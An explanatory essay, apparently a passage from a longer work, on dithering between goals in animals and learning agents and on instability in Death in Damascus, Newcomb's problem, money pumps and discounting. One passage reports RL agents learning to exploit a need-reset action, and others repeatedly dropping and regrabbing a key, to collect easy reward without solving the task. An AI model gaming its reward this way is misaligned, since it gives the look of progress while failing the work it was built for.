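A hypothetical animal must walk between food and water, which takes 3 steps each way. Its hunger and thirst each rise by 1 per step, except that hunger falls by 3 per step while it eats and thirst falls by 3 per step while it drinks. The animal leaves the food when its thirst exceeds its hunger by some margin g, and leaves the water when its hunger exceeds its thirst by g.

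Both needs rise equally during the walk, so the animal reaches the water with thirst still ahead of hunger by g. Each step of drinking lowers thirst by 3 and raises hunger by 1, which shifts the difference by 4. The animal stays until hunger is ahead by g, a shift of 2g, which takes g/2 steps. Total need falls by 2 per step, or by g over the visit. The walk adds 3 to each need, so the walk and the visit together change total need by 6 − g.

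| Margin g | Steps at each place | Change in total need per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +4 |
| 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | −2 |
| 12 | 6 | −6 |

With a margin of 4, the animal's total need rises by 2 every five steps, so it is 40 points higher after a hundred steps. The animal eventually dies on the way between food and water, even though it always walked towards whatever it needed most. This is *dithering*, switching between goals so often that the animal doesn't properly satisfy any of them. If it waits for a margin of 12 before switching, it recovers.

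The animal fails because it compares its needs without accounting for the walk, even though its preferences at any one moment are sound. A persistence margin crudely accounts for the walk by keeping the animal drinking after hunger has become the greater need. The right margin depends on the surroundings. If the walk took 5 steps instead of 3, the animal would need a margin of more than 10 to recover.

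A wide margin can also be dangerous, because it lets thirst climb higher. With any margin g above 6, the animal eventually settles into a routine in which it leaves the food with no hunger and a thirst of g, and reaches the water with a thirst of g + 3. Thirst therefore climbs to 15 on every round with a margin of 12, but only to 10 with a margin of 7. If a thirst of 14 were fatal, only the more persistent animal would die. However, the narrower margin reduces a large backlog of need more slowly, by 1 point every six and a half steps, compared with 6 points every nine steps for the margin of 12.

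The margin also slows the response to sudden changes. Suppose the animal is drinking, is equally hungry and thirsty, and a cold wind raises its hunger by 8. With a margin of 7 it leaves immediately, and with a margin of 12 it drinks for another step. That delay may not matter for hunger, but it would matter if the same margin delayed the animal's escape from a hawk.

### Persistence in robots and simulated animals

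*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes simulated agents whose needs are like leaking tanks. Each agent considers how important its needs are and how likely its plans are to succeed, then pursues the strongest motive. Because the tanks leak constantly, the strongest motive keeps changing, and the agent may cycle from one to the next. The paper calls this "motive fluttering", and researchers who build agents with several needs have met the problem repeatedly.

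Hormones and similar chemical states may be part of what keeps animals from dithering between high-level goals. Bryson argues in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* that these states have survived in higher animals because they solve this problem. They outlast the electrical signals that control the details of movement, so a drive can keep an animal at one task despite small changes in its circumstances. They also fade, unlike most of what an animal learns, so the drive does not keep it there permanently.

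Rohlfshagen and Bryson point out in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching* that too much persistence is also inefficient. A latch keeps an agent on its current goal until the need is satisfied well past the level at which the agent began pursuing it. Their flexible latch lets the agent reconsider its priorities when something interrupts it. In the example above, the animal would keep drinking undisturbed even if its hunger became slightly stronger than its thirst, but the hawk would make it compare its options again.

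Girard et al. tested persistence in a robot that had to keep itself supplied with energy. One controller was modeled on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, and their connections to the thalamus and cortex. The other was a winner-takes-all rule that always followed the strongest current signal. The robot switched back and forth between actions less and saved energy with the brain-like controller, partly because activity circulating through the controller's loops sustained whatever the robot was already doing.

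More recent work tries to derive the right amount of persistence from the agent's own estimates of value. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), an agent learns "options", courses of action that last several steps, and also learns a cost of abandoning the current one. The target for this cost is

max{0, value of the current option − value of the best alternative}.

If drinking is worth 10 and walking to the food is worth 7, an agent that leaves the water gives up 3. If walking to the food is worth 10 or more, it gives up nothing by leaving. These values are estimates of long-run reward. An agent that compares them correctly needs no extra margin to prevent dithering, even though the loss from leaving vanishes when the options are equal, because an accurate estimate of the value of going to the food already accounts for the walk. The thirsty animal needed a margin because it compared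 present needs. While an agent is still learning, errors in its estimates could make it dither again.

Some conflicts require foresight, which no margin between the motives can supply. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a test in which an agent earns reward by following a moving band of light while its satiety and hydration fall. It should break off to forage for beans and then return to the light. A salty bean brings an immediate benefit but dehydrates the agent later, so the agent should have a hydrating bean in reserve before it eats the salty one, because it will be too late to look for one once thirst has become the stronger motive.

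### What agents learn when they have several needs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic version measures the agent's distance from its ideal state as a single quantity, the drive, and rewards the agent for reducing it. Suppose the drive is the sum of the squares of the needs. Reducing hunger from 6 to 5 then brings a reward of 36 − 25 = 11, but reducing it from 2 to 1 brings only 3. So food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent, although the drive function never changes. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The agent therefore gains nothing by starving itself to enjoy a meal, since it loses as much reward while its hunger grows as it later gains by eating.

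Other designs set a minimum for each need. The foraging agent in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) receives positive reward only while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum, so extra food cannot make up for thirst, and filling any store completely earns no extra reward.

A designer can also train a separate sub-agent for each need. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes sub-agents that learn independently and compete only when the whole agent selects an action. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* compared agents made of sub-agents with undivided agents in simulations where they had to keep several bodily variables stable. The agents made of sub-agents satisfied their overall needs much better.

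Some researchers think bounded needs are safer to optimise because they give an agent less reason to take any one goal to extremes. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built a set of benchmarks around such objectives in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*. But Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that a bounded reward can still ruin an agent's learning. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had needs for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, and could earn at most 0.75 per episode by relieving them. Some agents had an additional action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action ended with an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

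These agents' reward function favoured completing the task over settling for the easy satisfaction. In every layout that Metoyer checked, some route that reached the goal earned more than 0.75, the most an agent could earn without reaching it. The best policy was to reset the needs once or twice and then solve the task, but most of the agents never learned this and went on acting almost at random. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset still left 17 of 20 runs unsolved, but raising it to 0.1 led the agents to solve the task in every run. An observer who assumed that these agents were maximising something would have wrongly concluded that they preferred the easy satisfaction to the task.

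When needs grew quickly, some agents without the reset action learned to drop the key and pick it up again, over and over. This relieved one need while the other two rose to their maximum, which is the opposite of dithering. These agents' average return was −0.94, although every layout had a solution with a return of at least 0.97.

Two experiments with *active inference* agents, which choose actions expected to bring about the observations they prefer, distinguish how accurately an agent senses a need from how much weight it gives that need. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave a forager noisy readings of its hunger, thirst and suffocation. One version read every signal correctly 65 per cent of the time. Another read the signal for its most urgent need correctly 90 per cent of the time and the others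 57 per cent. Across 32 runs on each of 11 layouts, the first version survived 20 per cent of trials and the second 41 per cent. Favouring the *least* urgent need was worse than treating all the signals equally. In a smaller comparison, a rule that made attention persist also beat equal treatment, but so did every other rule that directed attention according to need. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the agent can shift attention from hunger to thirst without walking anywhere.

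In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) compared this sharpening of perception with a direct change in preferences, which made water more desirable as estimated thirst grew and food more desirable as estimated hunger grew. If either need became critical, a large penalty on everything else overrode the ordinary comparison. The agent died if it ran out of food, water or oxygen, and drinking used up oxygen. On the original 11 layouts, the unmodified agent survived for 56 per cent of the episode on average. Changing its preferences raised this to 67 per cent, sharpening its perception to 83, and doing both to 94. The gain from changing preferences alone could have been chance, but on 72 further layouts both changes improved average survival, and each helped more when combined with the other.

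## When leaning towards an option weakens the case for it

Sometimes an option looks worse to a person as soon as he expects to choose it. Gibbard and Harper (1978) illustrate this with an old story in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

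Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death made a highly reliable prediction weeks ago of where he would be, and wrote the name of that city in an appointment book. The man dies if the book is right and lives if it is wrong. At first he leans towards Aleppo. But if he is about to go to Aleppo, Death probably wrote "Aleppo", so he had better stay in Damascus. Once he expects to stay, Death probably wrote "Damascus", so he had better go.

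The employee choosing between insurance plans wavered because her attention moved, while the average value of each plan stayed the same. The man in Damascus can keep everything in view, and how much he values life and dislikes travel stays constant. Only his opinion about the book changes, and his only new evidence is which city he is leaning towards. The woman at the pool could have heard about the failed boiler before she began to deliberate. The man has no similar fact to learn early, because his final opinion about the book depends on which city he is leaning towards at the end of his deliberation.

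### Causal and evidential expected utility

Suppose that life is worth 1, the journey subtracts 0.1, and Death's prediction is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever city the man ends up in.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0.9 | −0.1 |

*Evidential decision theory*, which the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, weights each outcome by how likely it is *given that the man performs the act*. If he stays, there is a 1 per cent chance that Death is in Aleppo, so staying is worth 0.01. Going is worth 0.01 × 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.09. An evidential reasoner therefore stays, because he will almost certainly die either way and staying avoids the camel ride. His estimate of how likely he is to go is not part of the calculation, so leaning towards either option does not change the result.

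*Causal decision theory* weights the outcomes by how likely the man now thinks it is that Death is in each city, because nothing he does can change what is in the book. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, puts the principle in terms of promoting good outcomes, even by acts that indicate bad outcomes they do not cause. Let p be the man's credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo, and q his credence that Death will be there. Then

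q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p,

value of staying = q,

value of going = 0.9(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0.9 − q.

Going and staying are equally good when q = 0.45, which makes p about 0.449. Going is better if he thinks he is less likely than that to go, and staying is better if he thinks he is more likely. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, multiplies the same payoffs by ten and gives the balance point as 0.474, but those payoffs and a 99 per cent reliable prediction yield 0.449.

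The usual argument for the causal rule uses Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box or both. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if he expected you to leave the transparent one. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the case with a predictor who is right nine times in ten. The evidential value of taking only the opaque box is $900,000, and that of taking both is $101,000. But the million is already there or not, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both, so a causal reasoner does.

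He doesn't waver over it, either. As he becomes surer that he will take both boxes, he becomes surer that the opaque one is empty, but taking both is still better than taking one. The man in Damascus wavers because his leaning is evidence of where Death is, and his best option depends on where Death is.

### Following the man's deliberation

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms described how such deliberation might proceed. Pacuit's lecture slides, *Models of Strategic Reasoning* (2012), set out Skyrms's terms. A deliberator's credences in her possible acts make up her *state of indecision*, and the expected utility of that state is the *status quo*. She raises her credence in an act only if the act is better than the status quo, a condition Skyrms calls *seeking the good*. She knows that further thought may change which act looks best, so she does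 not simply perform the one that looks best now.

One rule of this kind comes from the mathematician John Nash. An act's *covetability* is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it does not. At each step,

new credence = (k × old credence + covetability of the act) / (k + total covetability of all acts).

The number k is the "index of caution". The higher it is, the less the deliberator adjusts her credences at each step.

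Suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.2 that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.206, so staying is worth 0.206 and going 0.694. The status quo is worth 0.2 × 0.694 + 0.8 × 0.206, or about 0.304. Going is worth 0.390 more than that. With k = 1, his new credence that he will go is (0.2 + 0.390)/1.390 = 0.425. The table shows how his credence changes from starts of 0.2 and 0.9, for a cautious deliberator and a jumpy one.

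| Step | k = 1, start at 0.2 | k = 1, start at 0.9 | k = 0.1, start at 0.2 | k = 0.1, start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.501 | 0.837 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.477 | 0.114 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.465 | 0.870 | 0.106 |
| Eventually | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.106 and 0.873 in turn | 0.106 and 0.873 in turn |

An online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* by wo (2008), applies this rule to Death in Damascus for any starting point and any k.

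The cautious deliberator never changes his mind. If he starts at 0.2, going looks better to him at every step, but by less and less. If he starts at 0.9, the same is true of staying. The back-and-forth in the story appears only when he adjusts his credences a lot at once. With these payoffs, the threshold is near k = 0.24. Below that value, he moves away from 0.449 even if he starts very close to it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, makes the general point that continuous adjustment settles in this problem without oscillating, whereas separate steps may oscillate unless they shrink as deliberation goes on.

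So the wavering comes partly from the problem and partly from the deliberator. His caution affects whether he reaches the balance point but not where that point lies, since all rules that seek the good have the same resting points. If someone interrupts the jumpy man when his credence in going is 0.106, going is worth 0.79 to him and staying 0.11, so he sets off. One step later, staying is worth 0.87 and going 0.03, so he would stay. In the simple accumulation model, more time makes a person more likely to choose the option she favours on average. More time has no such effect on this man, whose choice depends only on when he is interrupted.

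### Acts that nobody can be content with

Jeffrey wanted evidential theory to give the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, so he proposed that people should choose only *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure that she will do it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this exact. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of act B, using the beliefs the agent would have if she learned that she was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if

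U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B.

If the man is sure that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death is there is 0.99, so going is worth −0.09 and staying is worth 0.99. If he is sure that he will stay, staying is worth 0.01 and going is worth 0.89. Neither act is ratifiable, because each is worth less than the other once he is sure he will do it, whereas taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable.

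Skyrms shows that this limits what an agent can know about herself. Suppose she is sure that she will maximise expected utility once she has all her information, and she also knows how she would break any tie. He proves that she must then already be sure that she will choose a ratifiable act. But in his "Mean Demon" case, neither act is ratifiable. A demon who never errs predicts her choice, then charges her 50 if she chooses the first act and he predicted it, 100 if she chooses the second and he predicted that, and nothing otherwise. An agent facing this demon therefore can't both be sure that she will maximise and know how she would break a tie. If she is sure that she will maximise but doesn't know how she would break a tie, she must think it two-thirds likely that she will choose the first act, which gives each act an expected cost of 33.3.

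In other decisions, leaning towards an option strengthens the case for it. Skyrms's "Nice Demon" pays an agent 1 if he predicted the first act and she chooses it, and 2 if he predicted the second and she chooses that. Leaning towards either act makes it look better, so both are ratifiable. Suppose a causal reasoner starts out 90 per cent sure that she will choose the first act. The first act is then worth 0.9 to her and the second only 0.2, so she becomes surer still of the first and ends up with 1, while people who choose the second get 2. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015) takes its title from these two kinds of case. Huttegger counts them among the philosophers who lean towards evidential theory. That theory is appealing here because an evidential reasoner chooses the second act whatever she expected to do at first.

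### What to do at the balance point

When the man's credence in going reaches 0.449, both cities look equally good and he has no reason to adjust it further. Theorists disagree about whether he has to reach this credence before he acts.

Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that an ideally rational person must be at the balance point from the start, because such a person would never have the wrong credences. On this view, the steps in the table are only an aid to finding the right ones. Arntzenius also counts foreseeable regret against an act. He treats a person who acts at the balance point as performing a *mixed act*, here going with probability 0.449 and staying with probability 0.551.

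James Joyce's 2012 argument rests on the principle that a person should take account of all freely available, relevant information before she decides. The man gets new information each time he notices which way he is leaning, and he stops getting it only at the balance point, where he may pick either city. Joyce does not think that foreseeing regret makes the choice irrational, since the man would regret either one.

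Armendt thinks that both add an unnecessary requirement to causal theory. On his view, the theory applies at every moment of deliberation, and the right act is always the one that looks best on the man's current beliefs. If he has to leave when his credence in going is 0.2, he should go. Joyce would agree when further thought is costly, so they disagree less than it seems. Armendt also points out that hardly anyone can compute the balance point of a problem with untidy payoffs, but a person can often see after a step or two that she is heading for a tie. He suggests that she then just pick an option.

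This is sensible advice, but it does not explain how deliberation ends. Suppose the man picks Aleppo and starts to pack. If he notices his choice, his credence that he will go rises towards 1, and staying looks far better again. A tie-break will not end his deliberation unless he acts at once or ignores this kind of evidence. Armendt accepts that the man will have grounds for regret whichever city he picks. But then his deliberation ends because he decides to end it, much as Hobbes's succession of appetites simply stops.

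Andy Egan argued in 2007 that some decisions of this kind refute causal theory. In his best-known example, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and fairly confident that she will not shoot. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. Egan gives no exact probabilities, so suppose Mary thinks her chance of hitting is 0.1 if she is someone who will shoot, and 0.9 if not. If her credence that she will shoot is s, then shooting is worth 8 − 16s. At s = 0.1 it is worth 6.4, so causal theory favours shooting. Egan thinks this is plainly irrational, because Mary can be confident that shooting would turn out worse than not shooting.

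Armendt replies that she does not expect this at s = 0.1. She expects it only after she has begun to lean towards shooting, and by then causal theory favours holding back (at s = 0.9, shooting is worth −6.4). Egan has compared advice based on her earlier beliefs with her later beliefs. Armendt also asks why she should stop thinking at that point. If she now expects to hold back, she probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks good again.

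Armendt's reply seems to defeat the charge that following causal theory leads Mary to do what she expects to turn out badly. But causal theory also implies that shooting is as reasonable as holding back when she reaches the balance point at s = 0.5, and the reply does not show that this is true. Egan and the people he asked think that only holding back is rational. Armendt considers this intuition unreliable because it comes from following the deliberation for only one step. Evidential theory supports the intuition, because shooting has an evidential value of −8 and holding back has a value of 0.

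### The price of a coin

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), makes a different complaint about Death in Damascus in *Dicing with Death*, a short paper from the same year. Suppose someone offers to sell the man a coin that will decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will use the coin, but not how it will land. The man has a 1 per cent chance of survival if he chooses for himself and a 50 per cent chance if he uses the coin, so the coin is surely worth a small fee.

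A causal reasoner will not pay it. Half the time the coin sends him to Aleppo and half the time it keeps him in Damascus, so before the fee it is worth the average of the two,

½(0.9 − q) + ½q = 0.45.

This is the same whatever he believes about Death. But the better of the two cities is always worth at least 0.45, since the larger of two numbers is never below their average. So he always prefers one of the cities to the coin, however small the fee. An evidential reasoner values staying at 0.01 and would pay up to 0.44 for the coin.

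The causal theorist can reply that Death is already waiting in one of the cities, and that the 1 per cent figure only describes how people who choose for themselves tend to fare. If the man thinks Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, he has a better than even chance of surviving in Damascus, and the coin would only make things worse. But this reply sounds strained at the balance point, where the man values each city at 0.45, as if he had a fair chance of living, while believing that he has a 99 per cent chance of dying. These are consistent, because the values describe what each act would bring about given his uncertainty about the book, while the 99 per cent also takes account of how his act matches the book, but they are still an uncomfortable basis for turning down a cheap coin.

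Some causal decision theorists therefore allow the man to randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose the city would be ratifiable in the version without a travel cost, as long as Death cannot foresee the result. But Armendt, following Paul Weirich, points out that the story can rule this out by having Death punish anyone who uses a coin. A theory should address that version of the problem too.

Another response is to question the story. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent who follows updateless decision theory and so chooses a general policy for responding to such warnings. This agent asks how Death decides whom to speak to. Death cannot truthfully warn everyone who is about to die, because some people who would die in Damascus would flee to safety in Aleppo if he warned them. So how a person would respond to a warning affects whether Death can give it,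 and the causal and evidential calculations above leave this out.

The dispute about prediction extends to determinism, because the past and the laws of nature are rather like a predictor who is always right if they fix everything people do. In a 2013 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), Ahmed describes a case where causal theory violates its own motivating principles. He argues that the only escape implies that free choice is incompatible with determinism. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers a dilemma about determinism that Adam Elga posed for causal theory. Her defence of the theory relies on the fact that causal expected utilities shift with the agent's credences about her own act, which is also what troubles the man in Damascus.

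### When an evidential reasoner studies his own motives

An evidential reasoner may also change her mind in Damascus if she learns about herself as she deliberates. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that whatever enables a predictor to foresee a rational person's act must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner with this knowledge would then take both boxes.

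Skyrms tested this with a model of deliberation in which the link between act and prediction weakens as the agent becomes sure what she will do. He found that she can get stuck almost, but not fully, certain that she will take one box. Huttegger changed the model so that the link weakens as deliberation goes on, whether or not she is close to certainty. With that change, she always ends up taking both boxes.

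Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus and found that the answer depends on how the link weakens. Let a be the chance that Death is in Aleppo if the man goes there, and b the chance that Death is in Aleppo if he stays in Damascus. The evidential value of going is 0.9 − a, and that of staying is b. At the start a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, so he prefers to stay. As he learns about his motives, a and b move closer together. If they meet at 0.5, staying is worth 0.5 and going 0.4, so he still prefers to stay. If they meet at 0.3, staying is worth 0.3 and going 0.6, so he now prefers to go. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 wherever the two chances meet. Khan concludes that Huttegger's approach cannot bring the two theories together in Death in Damascus without more questionable assumptions.

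### Can a deliberator predict her own act?

The dynamics assume that, while deciding, the man has a credence about where he will go. The American philosopher Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have such credences, with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn had taken a similar position in 1977.

Levi's main reason is that a person who deliberates must regard each of her options as open. If she is certain that she will choose rationally, and she works out that swimming is the rational choice, she must be certain that she will not go home. But then she no longer regards going home as possible, so she has nothing left to decide, and it is too late to use a theory to advise her against it.

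This is a good argument against being certain of one's act while deliberating. Skyrms accepts that much, and Pacuit quotes his remark that a deliberator who is absolutely sure what he will do "needn't deliberate". But a credence of 0.449 isn't certainty. To be certain, the man would have to know both that he will choose rationally and what the rational choice is, and the Mean Demon shows that an agent sometimes cannot know both.

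Levi and Spohn also appeal to bets. A standard way to measure someone's credence in an event is to find the price at which she would buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose the man holds a ticket that pays 0.2 if he goes to Aleppo. The ticket makes going more attractive, so the two cities are now equally good when 1.1 − q = q. The bet has therefore raised the credence it was supposed to measure, from 0.449 to 0.551 at the balance point.

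In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek defends credences about one's own acts and rejects the betting arguments against them. Those arguments seem to show only that bets are a poor way to measure credences in these cases. A large bet on whether someone will sleep well tonight may keep her awake, but she can still have an opinion about how she will sleep. A bet also has less effect when the stakes are smaller. A prize of 0.001 moves the man's balance point by only about 0.0005.

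If Levi were right, causal theory would no longer be unstable here, because the man would have a credence about the book but none about what he will do. If q were 0.3, going would be worth 0.6 and staying 0.3, so he would go. But he would be ignoring his knowledge that people who go to Aleppo nearly always find Death there. Armendt insists that a rational choice should use all of a person's relevant beliefs at the time, and this seems to be one of them. An evidential reasoner would be less affected, because he uses only the chance that Death is in Aleppo *if* he goes, never his credence in going. The usual definition of that chance divides by the credence in going, but he could treat the chance as basic instead.

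While people are still making up their minds, they seem to have rough expectations about what they will do. The woman on the bench may well think she will probably go home. It is less plausible that she has a precise credence, notices every change in it, and recalculates the value of each option each time. The man needs to do all of this to reach 0.449, but he needs much less to notice that Aleppo looks worse whenever he is about to leave for it.

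## Which reversals count as incoherent

The man in Damascus changes his mind because his evidence changes, and the employee choosing an insurance plan changes hers because her attention shifts. Both may still have consistent preferences. To judge which reversals are inconsistent, decision theorists usually start from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

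### The expected-utility theorem

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the theorem's four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. *Continuity* requires, for example, that if the woman by the pool prefers swimming to coffee and coffee to going home, there is some lottery between swimming and going home that she likes exactly as much as the coffee. *Independence* requires that her preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. If she prefers swimming to coffee, she must also prefer a coin toss between swimming and going home to one between coffee and going home.

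Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Once we choose a zero and a unit, the person's preferences determine all the other numbers. For example, if going home is worth 0 and swimming is worth 1, and she is indifferent between the coffee and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of swimming and a 25 per cent chance of going home, then the coffee is worth 0.75.

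The theorem does not prove that anyone must satisfy the axioms. The theorist works out the utility numbers from a person's preferences, so the theorem also does not imply that she calculates anything or that utility causes her choices.

The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 that many people violate independence. In the encyclopedia's version of his example, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

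| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice: safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice: gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice: safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Let $0 have a utility of 0. The first choice then implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is more than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second implies that it is less. No utility function for money can produce both. But these people do not seem foolish. They say that winning nothing is worse if they have turned down a certain $2,400 than if they would probably have won nothing anyway. A defender of the axioms needs a further argument to show that they are making a mistake.

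### The money pump

The usual argument against intransitive preferences is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes devised in 1955. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Dynamic Choice*, 2007), Alex prefers computers of type A to type B, B to C, and C to A. He owns a C and has $100, and he would pay a dollar to exchange any of the computers for one he prefers. A dealer sells him a B for his C and a dollar, then an A for his B and a dollar, then a C for his A and a dollar. Alex now has the type of computer he started with and $97, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

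This works if Alex takes each offer as it comes. Suppose instead he knows that there will be three offers and that the dealer will leave as soon as he refuses one. He can then reason backwards. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him with a C and $97. Refusing the second leaves him with a B and $99, which he prefers. He therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps the B. If the dealer plans four trades, the same reasoning leads Alex to decline even the first. Either way, he doesn't pay for something he could have kept for free.

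In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) answers with a different series of offers, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The dealer first offers to go away for a dollar. If Alex refuses, the dealer offers to swap his C for an A at no charge. If Alex refuses that too, the dealer offers to swap the C for a B, also at no charge. The dealing ends as soon as Alex accepts an offer.

| Offer | If Alex accepts | If Alex refuses |
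|---|---|---|
| Third | B and $100 | C and $100 |
| Second | A and $100 | He gets the third offer and ends with B and $100 |
| First | C and $99 | He gets the second offer and ends with A and $100 |

Alex prefers the middle column on each line, so his foresight leads him to pay a dollar to keep the computer he already has. He could have kept both the computer and the dollar by refusing three times.

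Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight required Alex to assume that he would choose rationally later, even at stages he could reach only by having already chosen irrationally. It is unclear why he should assume this. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to avoid the problem. In their Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward reasoning recommends also ends the dealing, so Alex needs to assume he will choose rationally only at stages he could reach without a mistake.

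Gustafsson accepts that Alex's choice is sensible given what Alex expects to do next, and blames the preferences that put him in this position. He also assumes that if a set of preferences forces a loss like this in any possible situation, however unlikely, those preferences are irrational everywhere, because being rational should not depend on luck. His argument relies heavily on this assumption, since Alex may never meet such a dealer, and then his preferences do him no harm. But someone who cares only about the practical harm of cyclic preferences has other reasons to worry about them.

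In 1993, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one, although he would much rather stay at 0 than end up in agony at 1,000. If he follows his preference each week, he ends up with $10 million and a life he finds unbearable, even though nobody has cheated him.

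Gustafsson constructs pumps for the other axioms too, and the one for independence can be applied to Allais's tickets. Consider a woman who takes the gamble in the second choice, but would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. She now holds the gamble she chose, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. A dealer offers to leave her alone if she pays him a dollar. If she doesn't pay and the ticket drawn is between 1 and 34, he will tell her so and offer her a certain $2,400 for her gamble. She knows that she would accept. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore gives her a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, which she likes less than her present 33 per cent chance of $2,500. If she dislikes it enough, she pays, although she could have kept her gamble for free by refusing both offers.

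His argument for continuity uses only something close to a money pump, in which the dealer has to accept a tiny risk of giving something away. The argument for completeness needs extra assumptions about preferential gaps.

### When time overturns a plan

The agent's preferences stay the same in all these pumps, so the pumps don't cover the woman who packs her swimming bag on Sunday night and stays in bed on Monday. Her preferences may be complete and transitive at both times, even though her ranking changes.

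One common explanation is that people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and that this discount falls most steeply over the first few days. Suppose that a person's value for a reward is

amount / (1 + delay in days).

This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*. She can have $50 on one day or $100 three days later. The table shows how she values each reward as the day of the smaller one approaches.

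| Days until the $50 | Value of the $50 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers the $100. She values the two equally when 50/(1 + d) = 100/(4 + d), or d = 2, and she prefers the $50 once it is less than two days away. She has learned nothing new, and the amounts and dates haven't changed. A three-day delay matters much more to her when it begins today than when it begins next week.

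Under *exponential discounting*, a reward keeps the same fraction f of its value for each day of delay, so $50 in d days is worth 50fᵈ and $100 in d + 3 days is worth 100fᵈ⁺³. The $100 is therefore worth 2f³ times as much as the $50, whatever d is. If f = 0.9, this ratio is about 1.46, and the person always prefers to wait for the $100. If f = 0.75, it is about 0.84, and she always prefers the $50. An exponential discounter can therefore be very impatient without her preference ever reversing as the rewards get closer.

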